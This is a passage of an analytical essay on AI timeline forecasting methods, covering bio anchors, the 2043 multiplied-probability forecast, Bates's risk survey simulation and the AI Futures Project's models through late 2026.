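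Astral Codex Ten also argues that the choice of anchors mattered little, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same dates. The weighted average of the six medians on a logarithmic scale is indeed about 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP, almost exactly the medium-horizon figure. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that Yudkowsky's point about method stands, because estimating the required computing is the hard part of the forecast and Cotra got it seriously wrong.

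The date alone is weak evidence for either side. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are about 18 years apart at Cotra's growth rates but only seven years apart at growth of 10.7-fold a year, so almost any anchor in that range would give a date that now seems reasonable. A correct forecast of around 2030 would therefore do little to show that the brain was a good guide.

If effective training compute had grown 10.7-fold every year from GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest training run of 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well past the lifetime anchor's median, and no model has yet had an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, which is some direct evidence against that anchor. This estimate is still about 20 times below the short-horizon anchor's median.

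Astral Codex Ten rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems could already do tasks that take people about an hour. This mixes two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each training example, while METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long a finished model's tasks would take a person. A model trained mostly on short examples may still manage long tasks, and Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor a 20% weight partly because she thought skills learned from short examples might carry over to longer tasks.

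## A 2023 forecast that multiplied ten conditional probabilities

Cotra assumed that only one of her anchors was right, so she weighted the anchors and added them up. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders instead listed ten events that all have to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by then. They estimated the probability of each event given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

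Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest that Open Philanthropy ran on views about AI. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders works at OpenAI. Sanders described the pair as very bullish on AI progress, so the low figure comes partly from the contest's demanding definition. The contest defined transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set at $25 an hour. This excludes a superhuman system that costs more, or a cheap one that fails at many jobs.

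The estimate depends as much on the deadline as on the definition. Sanders's quick guess for 2053 was about 3%, more than seven times the figure for 2043, and he and Allyn-Feuer gave 41% for 2100.

### The ten steps

| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
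| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

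The first five steps bring the chance down to about 1%, and the five possible derailments then reduce it by less than a factor of three. The list includes robots because the definition covers physical work. Sanders told readers who thought robots were unnecessary that they could set that step to 100%, which gives a final estimate of 0.67%.

Changing the odds of every step shows how much the total depends on the authors' judgement. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, and doubling them gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Doubling the odds of every step raises the third step from 16% to 28% and the total to 3.3%. Quadrupling them gives a total of 14%, and halving them gives 0.02%.

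Forecasters can easily be wrong by a factor of two in the odds on questions like these. If each of the ten probabilities is typically off by that much and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of about 2.6. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product is 8 times too low or 19 times too high. The same two people estimated all ten steps, so someone who thinks they were too pessimistic about one technology has some reason to expect the same error in the others.

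### What the conditional probabilities achieve

One reader objected that the steps are correlated and that only the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied. The steps are certainly correlated, but the chain rule allows for this because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed several probabilities they had adjusted for this reason. They assumed that a world on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and would have very cheap and efficient chips by today's standards. Their unconditional estimates for both were substantially lower. They also expected such a world to face a higher risk of war, disruptive regulation and engineered pandemics, but a lower risk of natural pandemics.

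The fifth step shows how large such an adjustment can be. The forecast puts the probability of making enough chips at 51% and of generating enough power at 57%. Multiplying those figures would give 29%, but the forecast uses 46%, which implies a 90% chance of enough power if there are enough chips. The two are plausibly correlated because a boom in AI would pay for both.

The 16% estimate for the third step, however, does assume that the computing AGI will need is independent of the improvement in hardware. If a general pace of technology drives both, fast progress would both reduce the need and make hardware cheaper, and 16% would be somewhat too low. With the spreads from the first example of a computing shortfall, a correlation of −0.5 would raise the estimate to 20%.

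Conditional probabilities are also hard to judge, because each success should change the forecaster's view of the world. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 10% chance that technological progress is fast and a 90% chance that it is slow. Each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow, and the steps are independent within either scenario.

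| Step | Chance before any step has succeeded | Chance if all the earlier steps have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 36% | 45% |
| Third | 36% | 60% |
| Fourth | 36% | 75% |
| Fifth | 36% | 84% |
| All five | 0.6% | 6.1% |

By the fifth step, the forecaster should be 90% sure of living in the fast world, although that seemed unlikely at the start. A forecaster who makes only part of this adjustment will get a total between 0.6% and 6.1%. In the 2043 forecast, the values for the first five steps are 60, 40, 16, 60 and 46%, with no upward trend. The lack of a trend proves little because the steps differ in difficulty, but the 16% for the third step is conditional on researchers having solved the first two problems.

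Erich Grunewald, another reader, found a step where the condition seemed not to have affected the estimate. The paper used the historical chance of a severe depression, about 10% in twenty years, for a world on track for AGI. Grunewald thought a world where AI already did a fifth of today's work would be much less prone to depressions. He also thought perhaps one financial crisis in ten would derail AI, while the paper's figures implied one in two.

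Sanders answered that the early AGI they had in mind might take between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations to train, and could not help build the computers used to train it. They could condition only on its weaker predecessors, which would change the economy less. This is a good reply about AGI itself, but it doesn't establish how much the predecessors would do. In any case, removing the depression step would raise the total only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

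### When a surplus can make up for a shortfall

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the forecast split the question in the wrong way. He noted that if five independent quantities each follow a bell curve, there is a one in 32 chance that all of them are above average, but a one in two chance that their sum is. A project may fall short in one area and still succeed, because better algorithms can make up for weaker chips, and a more capable AI can manage with cruder robots.

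The authors replied that they had used conditional probabilities, but as Christiano pointed out, that doesn't answer the objection. In the example, each quantity has a 50% chance of being above average regardless of the others, so the conditional probabilities are correct. Multiplying them correctly gives a one in 32 chance that all five quantities are above average, but this is different from the chance that their total is large enough.

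The gap grows when success is less likely. Suppose algorithms, hardware and budgets are each expected to contribute two powers of ten of progress, with a standard deviation of one, and success requires six in total. The chance of reaching the total is 50%, but the chance that each contributes at least two is 12.5%, four times lower. If success requires eight, the chance of reaching the total is 12%, but the chance that each contributes at least a third of it is 1.6%, nearly eight times lower.

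How far this applies to the 2043 forecast depends on what the authors meant by each step. The third step allows some compensation, because they considered a wide range of computing needs, including those of algorithms far more efficient than the brain. Christiano had at first overlooked this, and he withdrew that part of his criticism. He then wondered what the first two steps were for, because cheap human-equivalent AI seemed to imply most of the conclusion by itself. Sanders explained that the 60% was the chance of algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. If "realistic" means affordable, the authors counted part of the same shortfall twice, in the first step and the third.

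They also used some evidence more than once. Self-driving cars had taken much longer than many people predicted, and the authors cited this delay to support their doubts about both algorithms and the speed of learning. They also thought matching a human driver might take more computing than the cars had. Christiano replied that each of these problems could explain the delay on its own. Suppose there are two possible obstacles, each 50% likely beforehand, and either one is enough to cause a delay. After the delay, each is 67% likely. But learning that the first obstacle was present returns the probability of the second to 50%, because the first already explains the delay.

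The low probability for the third step, cost, was based on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, about a hundred thousand to a million times Carlsmith's central figure. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to go a bit lower. He calculated that reducing the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the third step. The overall probability would then be between 0.65% and 0.9%, so the headline claim would still be true after a large change in the most disputed number.

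### Derailments, and events that could speed things up

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the other half of the list. The forecasters expected that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would arrive in the last five years. If the first five steps succeed only just before the deadline, a war or pandemic has little time to derail progress, so a 62% chance of derailment is far too high. If the yearly risk were constant and added up to 62% over the whole period, the chance of derailment in the last two years would be only about 10%, and the overall probability of transformative AGI by 2043 would be close to 1%.

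Sanders replied that the derailments come before success. The first five values give the chance of developing transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the chance that nothing does. On this reading, a pandemic in 2025 could count as a derailment, and the 62% covers the full twenty years. Ngo doubted that the paper had kept to this reading, since some of its arguments about derailment assumed that AGI already existed, such as the argument that AI could help someone design a pathogen.

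He also thought a world that had massively expanded chip production would depend less on Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have assumed a distribution of factories too close to today's. Raising the probability for the war step from 70% to 85% would bring the total to 0.49%.

Ngo's most damaging objection was that the forecast included five steps for events that could slow AI down and none for events that could speed it up. He suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligent system that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. As an illustration, he gave each a 5% chance of putting a world that was behind schedule back on track. The chance that at least one does so is then 14%, which raises the forecast's total from 0.4%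 to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the total is 3.3%.

The illustration is exaggerated, because a boom alone would not rescue a world that would otherwise miss the deadline by fifty years, and Ngo admitted that derailing progress is probably easier than rescuing it. But rescues can happen in the 99% of cases where the first five steps fail, while derailments affect only the 1% where they succeed, so a small chance of rescue matters more than a large chance of derailment. Sanders had asked readers which alternative routes the framework missed, and these scenarios were good candidates. He accepted that the forecast had not given them any explicit probability, agreed that including them gives much higher numbers, and called it "very reasonable to do so".

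### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers distrusted the forecast before looking at its numbers, because its method resembled what Yudkowsky had called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small answer. Yudkowsky objected that a determined person can do this to almost any proposition, including ones that turn out to be true. His best-known example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he went on to win the nomination.

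Yudkowsky blamed three habits for making such estimates too low. People overlook other routes to the outcome. They don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. They also avoid extreme probabilities, even for stages that are almost certain.

The last habit resembles the bias towards 50% that Fox and Clemen described for yes-or-no questions. That bias leads people to overestimate the total risk from a long list of unlikely disasters and to underestimate the chance that a long chain of nearly certain stages will all happen.

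Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds. They considered whether they had missed parallel routes or failed to condition properly, and concluded that they had done neither. Their steps were deliberately general and did not assume a particular kind of algorithm. Their one firm assumption was that AGI would run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories. This is a fair defence against the charge of missing other technologies, but a weaker one against Ngo's three events, which would bring the same technology sooner.

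Other people deny that there is a fallacy. One commenter on the 2043 forecast argued that Yudkowsky had generalised from two examples, and that businesses multiply stages all the time. An online shop might estimate what share of people who see an advertisement will click on it, what share of those will put something in the basket, and what share of those will pay. In the commenter's experience, such estimates are fairly accurate, and much more accurate than guessing the overall rate. One surprising election result doesn't refute the method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

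The shop can count how many people with something in their basket went on to pay, so it observes the conditional probability directly, including the effect of every link between the stages. An AI forecaster can't do this, because nobody has observed a world that solved the first four steps towards AGI. The method therefore seems sound when there are records for each stage. When there are none, the two checks in the paper are the right ones to make, but a forecaster can fail them without noticing.

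Another commenter asked whether the chance of an error in the model was above 1%. If the framework has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and the true probability would be 20% in that case, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.4%. Under the same 20% assumption, a forecaster would need to be about 97% sure of the framework to keep the total under 1%. Sanders replied by asking which error the commenter had in mind and how to correct it. Correcting specific errors is a good way to improve a model, but model uncertainty also includes errors that nobody has found yet.

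### The steps in late 2026

The third step now looks the most doubtful. A language model performs about two FLOP per active parameter to produce one token, a short piece of text. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly 1/500,000 of the low end of the paper's estimate for the brain. Models of about this size can do long stretches of skilled programming on their own. A system that could do nearly every job might still need much more computing power. The paper also allows for early AGI that uses as little as 10^16 FLOP/s, but it treats such low figures as unlikely.

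The record on learning from experience is more mixed. Sanders argued that running more copies of an AI in parallel doesn't help much when it has to act in the real world, wait for the results and then adjust. In 2023 he thought it fairly likely that driverless taxis would be on the way to wide use across the United States by 2030. They now carry the public in several American cities, so he can count them as a forecasting success. But they took years of driving on real roads to master one occupation, which is the sort of delay his second step was about.

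Sanders and Christiano disagreed most about AI that does AI research. Christiano thought that automating research would radically shorten the wait for transformative AGI, as it does in Davidson's feedback loop, while Sanders expected researchers to run short of computers. If labour and capital matter equally and capital stays fixed, making labour four times as productive only doubles output, since the square root of four is two. Developers now have AI do much of their programming, but their spending on computers has also soared, so it is hard to tell from progress since 2023 who was right. That progress has been fast, which counts against the 60% probability of inventing the necessary algorithms more than against anything else Sanders said.

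None of the five derailments has stopped AI development so far. If their risks are spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all of them up to 2043 has risen from 38% to about 45%.

Neither author appears to have published a revised total. A reader who now gave 90% to each of the first two steps and 60% to the third, and kept the paper's values for robots and for chips and power, would get 6% with the updated figure for derailments. Raising the first three steps to 100% would give only 12%. Most of the remaining doubt then concerns robots, factories and wars, so the forecast depends heavily on whether it is about AI that can do nearly all work or AI that can do most work at a computer.

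### Drawing the values at random

Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. The entry also used a chain of conditional probabilities, but with a distribution for each step rather than the single values that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. It estimated the risk that an AI outside human control causes a catastrophe if people invent AGI. Bates adapted the chain from a report on AI risk by Joseph Carlsmith, who also wrote the brain estimate that Cotra used.

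Bates, whose background was in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, given that people invent AGI | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
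| It meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses control | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The product of the averages is 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 rounds of a simulation in which a computer drew one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers, which usually came from different people. About half of the products were below 3%, around 5% were above 50%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and very low values affect it much more than they affect the ordinary average.) Bates concluded that people concerned about AI had been overestimating the risk, because high and low answers do not cancel out when multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100%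 leaves the product at 1.3%.

That explains why a typical product is low, but the average is not low. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E stands for the average and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two tend to be high or low together. Bates's program drew each answer separately, which makes the covariance zero. The average of the products must then equal the product of the averages, 18.7%, apart from random noise and small adjustments to answers of 0% and 100%. Random sampling changed how the forecast described the spread of opinion, and left the average risk where it was.

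Whether 1.6% or 18.7% is the better summary depends on its use. If a world is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 40% risk of catastrophe, the geometric mean is 2%, but a catastrophe would happen in about 20% of such worlds. Anyone betting on a catastrophe, or deciding how much to spend on preventing one, needs the 20% figure.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no alien civilisations. The ordinary average can mislead in that case because it is an average of a count. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that there are none. A catastrophe of this kind happens at most once, so the average number of catastrophes equals the probability of one. Bates's advice to study which kind of world people live in still makes sense, because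 low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different responses.

Drawing the answers separately also discarded the links between each respondent's beliefs. Suppose half the respondents answer 90% to two questions and the other half answer 10% to both. Both questions average 50%, so separate draws give an average product of 25%. Keeping each person's answers together gives 81% for one half and 1% for the other, an average of 41%. The 16-point difference is the covariance between the two answers. With six such questions, separate draws give about 1.6%, while keeping the answers together gives about 27%.

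The survey contains a hint of such a link. When Bates asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe, the average answer was 23.2%, somewhat higher than 18.7%. Positive covariance would produce a gap in that direction, though people may also judge the whole differently from its parts. In one sensitivity check, which used the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, Bates acknowledged that the method would break any correlation Carlsmith had intended. Restoring the correlations would not change the geometric mean of 1.6%, because the average of a sum of logarithms is the same whether or not the logarithms are correlated. The geometric mean therefore does not reflect whether high answers occur together.

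The same formula applies to uncertainty about the ten values in the 2043 forecast. Suppose the authors set the odds either twice as high as they should be at every step or half as high at every step, and the two cases are equally likely. The two possible totals are 0.02% and 3.3%, which average 1.7%. Averaging the two probabilities for each step before multiplying gives only 0.41%. When a reader asked about the margin of error, Sanders answered that the 0.4% already reflected the authors' uncertainty. If the steps share an error like this, that is true only if the authors raised each later value to account for the evidence, from earlier successes, that their estimates were too low.

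## The AI Futures forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, gets its dates by adding up delays, whereas the 2043 forecast multiplied together the chances of meeting a deadline. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In the accompanying *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

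### Two ways of adding up the delays

The simpler of their two models extends METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete with a given success rate. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Lifland's median for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. If D is the time the horizon takes to double and n is the number of doublings still needed, then

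delay = D × n.

The median for D was 4.5 months. The model added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they have released, and shortened the timeline to account for AI speeding up research.

Lifland also gave a 45% chance that the doublings get easier, each taking 10% less time than the one before. The delay is then

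D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1,

which cannot exceed 10 × D, or 45 months, however many doublings remain.

The other model starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to cross seven gaps. The table gives Lifland's estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 2–144 |
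| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 0.8–45 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 0.5–4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5–6 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1–48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1–30 |

Lifland and Jurkovic set a correlation of 0.7 between these gaps because they expected that if one ability proved hard to achieve, the others probably would too. In each run, the program draws a set of correlated values from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and uses the gap at that percentile. Lifland and Jurkovic described no such correlation between the other inputs, and they do not appear to have published results for values other than 0.7.

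In a rough calculation for the six gaps below the first row, the average total is about 68 months whatever the correlation, but the median falls from about 40 months if the gaps are independent to about 30 at a correlation of 0.7. The ranges are so lopsided that six independent draws usually include at least one very long gap. When the draws are correlated, the long gaps cluster in the same runs, so more runs have none. The chance of crossing all six gaps within a year rises from about 5% to about 20%. Assuming independence would therefore have made the forecast's median later and its range narrower.

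The last row corresponds to "all other problems" in the car experiment, where people put too little in the residual category. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that Lifland and Jurkovic asked for a second opinion, gave it a median of 14.7 months, nearly three times Lifland's. *Comments on AI 2027* records the related objection that people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were much further from real work, so passing them obviously left a lot to do. That is a reason to expect fewer surprises than before, but it isn't enough to estimate how many months to allow for them.

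### What Johnson and titotal objected to

Peter Johnson and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, examined the model and its code in 2025. A main criticism was that the forecast hardly depended on what AI could already do. The formulas above show why this happens when a superhuman coder needs Lifland's median horizon of ten years and AI does not speed up research.

| Longest task AI can do at the start | Doublings needed | Delay at a constant pace | Delay if each doubling is 10% faster |
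|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| One second | 26 | 117 months | 42 months |
| One millisecond | 36 | 162 months | 44 months |

If each doubling of the task length AI can manage takes less time than the last, starting from one-second tasks instead of 15-minute tasks delays the goal by only five months. The date in those runs depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

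Lifland replied that anyone who enters a much shorter starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already speeding up, because the arguments for this are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but the April model used the same 45% probability for every starting horizon, so it treated two linked beliefs as independent. In May 2025 Lifland replaced the fixed probability with one that rises as the horizon lengthens.

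He credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the May changes. The largest corrected the April version's handling of diminishing returns in research and added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median. The revised link between growth and horizon added five months. In all, that model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the gaps model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

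The forecasters also accepted several of titotal's points. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent a typical run of the model, and that they could have made the assumption of accelerating growth more prominent. They withdrew one argument for that assumption, which relied on companies releasing models sooner after training. After titotal showed that their dates for RE-Bench did not fit their own time-horizon trend, they conceded that the gaps model might be better without the benchmark. But they defended fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores with a guessed maximum, arguing that the alternative was no fit at all.

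By December 2025 the AI Futures forecasters had found another error. The model was supposed to increase the speed-up from AI gradually until the arrival of the superhuman coder. If AI now makes research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87. The program used 3.06, which made the median forecast about nine months too early.

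### The AI Futures Model

The project released a new model in December 2025. The model's main early milestone, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

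Three relations do most of the work:

- effective compute = training compute × software efficiency
- research effort = research taste × experiment throughput
- yearly gain in software efficiency = S^(1 − β) × research effort

Throughput combines coding labour with the computing power available for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. S is software efficiency, and β sets how fast new improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a company whose software has become 100 times as efficient needs ten times the research effort to keep improving it by the same percentage each year. More effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and choose better experiments, which raises research effort. As in Davidson's model, this loop links the components within each run.

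The forecasters also set one correlation by hand, between the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. This correlation affects how fast AI progresses after an early success. In 17% of all runs, AI that has taken over research improves itself at least as explosively as in the AI 2027 model. The share is 35% among runs with a superhuman coder in 2027. The correlation explains only part of this increase, because some other parameters act both before and after the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, was unsure that the link should run in this direction. If automation comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, so the progress that follows could be faster.

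With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old time-horizon model with accelerating growth. About two of those years came from modeling a weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone. Updated parameter values, slower growth in computing and staff, and the computing needed for experiments added about a year each. Improvements to the model changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

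The result is still very sensitive to whether time-horizon doublings get easier. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, removing that acceleration moves the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, finds that this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa therefore left time horizon out and cut the model from 33 parameters to eight. His equation for software is

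yearly gain in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 99% of them multiplies effective labour by 100. If α is 0.2, that raises research output only about 2.5-fold. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

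METR drew the inputs independently, although the conversion into α and ζ leaves those two dependent. Kwa tested the inputs by fixing one at a time and redrawing the rest. β and the extra efficiency needed to automate more tasks had the largest effects, and he concluded that a median after 2036 would require high values of both. If "high" means above the 0.9 and 3.6 that he discusses, and both distributions are symmetrical, the chance of a high value is about 4% for β and 10% for the other input. Independent draws would both be high 0.4% of the time. If a common cause, such as a general tendency for AI gains to disappoint, always pushed both up together, the figure would be 4%. Fixing one input at a time cannot show this tenfold difference.

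### War, regulation and chips

None of these models simulates wars, new laws or chip shortages as random events. The April 2025 forecast explicitly assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies and no serious disruption to supply chains. Growth in computing is an input to the later model, so a user can represent a chip shortage by entering slower growth, but a war over Taiwan would probably affect investment and staff too.

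The forecasters instead adjusted the model's dates by hand to get an overall forecast. The table compares the medians.

| Forecast | Milestone | Model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 | 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
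| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |

All five adjustments make the date later, but for different reasons. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* says that FutureSearch added about a year for government intervention, geopolitical trouble such as an invasion of Taiwan, and companies that have setbacks or other priorities. FutureSearch's forecasters also found that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Lifland's December adjustment was mostly for mistakes he had not found and for shortages of training data.

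Lifland's experience supports adjusting for unknown mistakes. In April 2025 he had moved the gaps model's forecast from December 2028 to 2030, partly on instinct, and a month later the corrected model gave March 2030. But adjustments made by hand are hard for others to check. Readers cannot tell how much of the year and a half Lifland added in December is for data and how much is for errors, or whether either amount would change if AI progress sped up.

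In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns from causes such as war and regulation. Its documentation implied that the overall forecasts did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. Since then, all its forecasts have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, without such slowdowns.

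This makes the forecasts clearer, but readers still have to adjust them for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Multiplying 60% by the 75% chance of no such slowdown gives 45%. But a government is more likely to intervene if AI is visibly close to taking over research, so the reader needs the chance of a slowdown in worlds where the superhuman researcher would otherwise arrive by then. If that chance is 40%, the answer falls to 36%.

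### From 2030 back to 2027

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The AI 2027 scenario had also been fairly accurate about 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

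*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to extrapolating time horizon in August. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

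That date still depends heavily on uplift, which nobody has measured well. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give 2030. An Anthropic staff survey put it at 4, and with the 3.5-month doubling time that the surveys suggest, the date would be mid-2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizon, revenue and uplift "independently" gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But the three forecasts are not independent evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all of them and the full model uses the same projections of computing and staff each time. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results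 before setting his uplift parameters.

If each method's date has a typical error of two years, the average of three dates has a typical error of 1.2 years if the errors are independent, but 1.8 years if their correlation is 0.7, which is hardly better than using one method. The model combines the methods more safely. It gives each one a weight and mixes the three distributions, as Cotra did with her anchors, so agreement does not narrow the result. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the result was still too narrow. He lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

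In the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put only a 50% chance on its arrival before 2029. The group's new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

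METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, AI alone is making progress 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast. A speed-up at the bottom of that range would be a much weaker reason to expect 2027. All the forecasters updated on the same estimate, so an error in it would carry over to all their forecasts.

If they are right, the April 2025 model will have been more accurate than its better-built replacement, because the earlier model's exaggerated speed-ups would have offset some other error.

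### The case for broad timelines

Earlier in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people see the matter less clearly than they do. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

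He pointed out that the supposed advocates of short timelines had broad distributions too. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028 at the time, and his median was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. That meant a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Someone who heard only "2030" would plan for one of these cases and neglect the rest.

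Ord suggested that a mixture of several experts' distributions would be a decent forecast. A mixture preserves the links each expert sees between components, unlike the separate draws in Bates's survey. It can still be too narrow if the experts rely on the same data, and many of them rely on METR's data.

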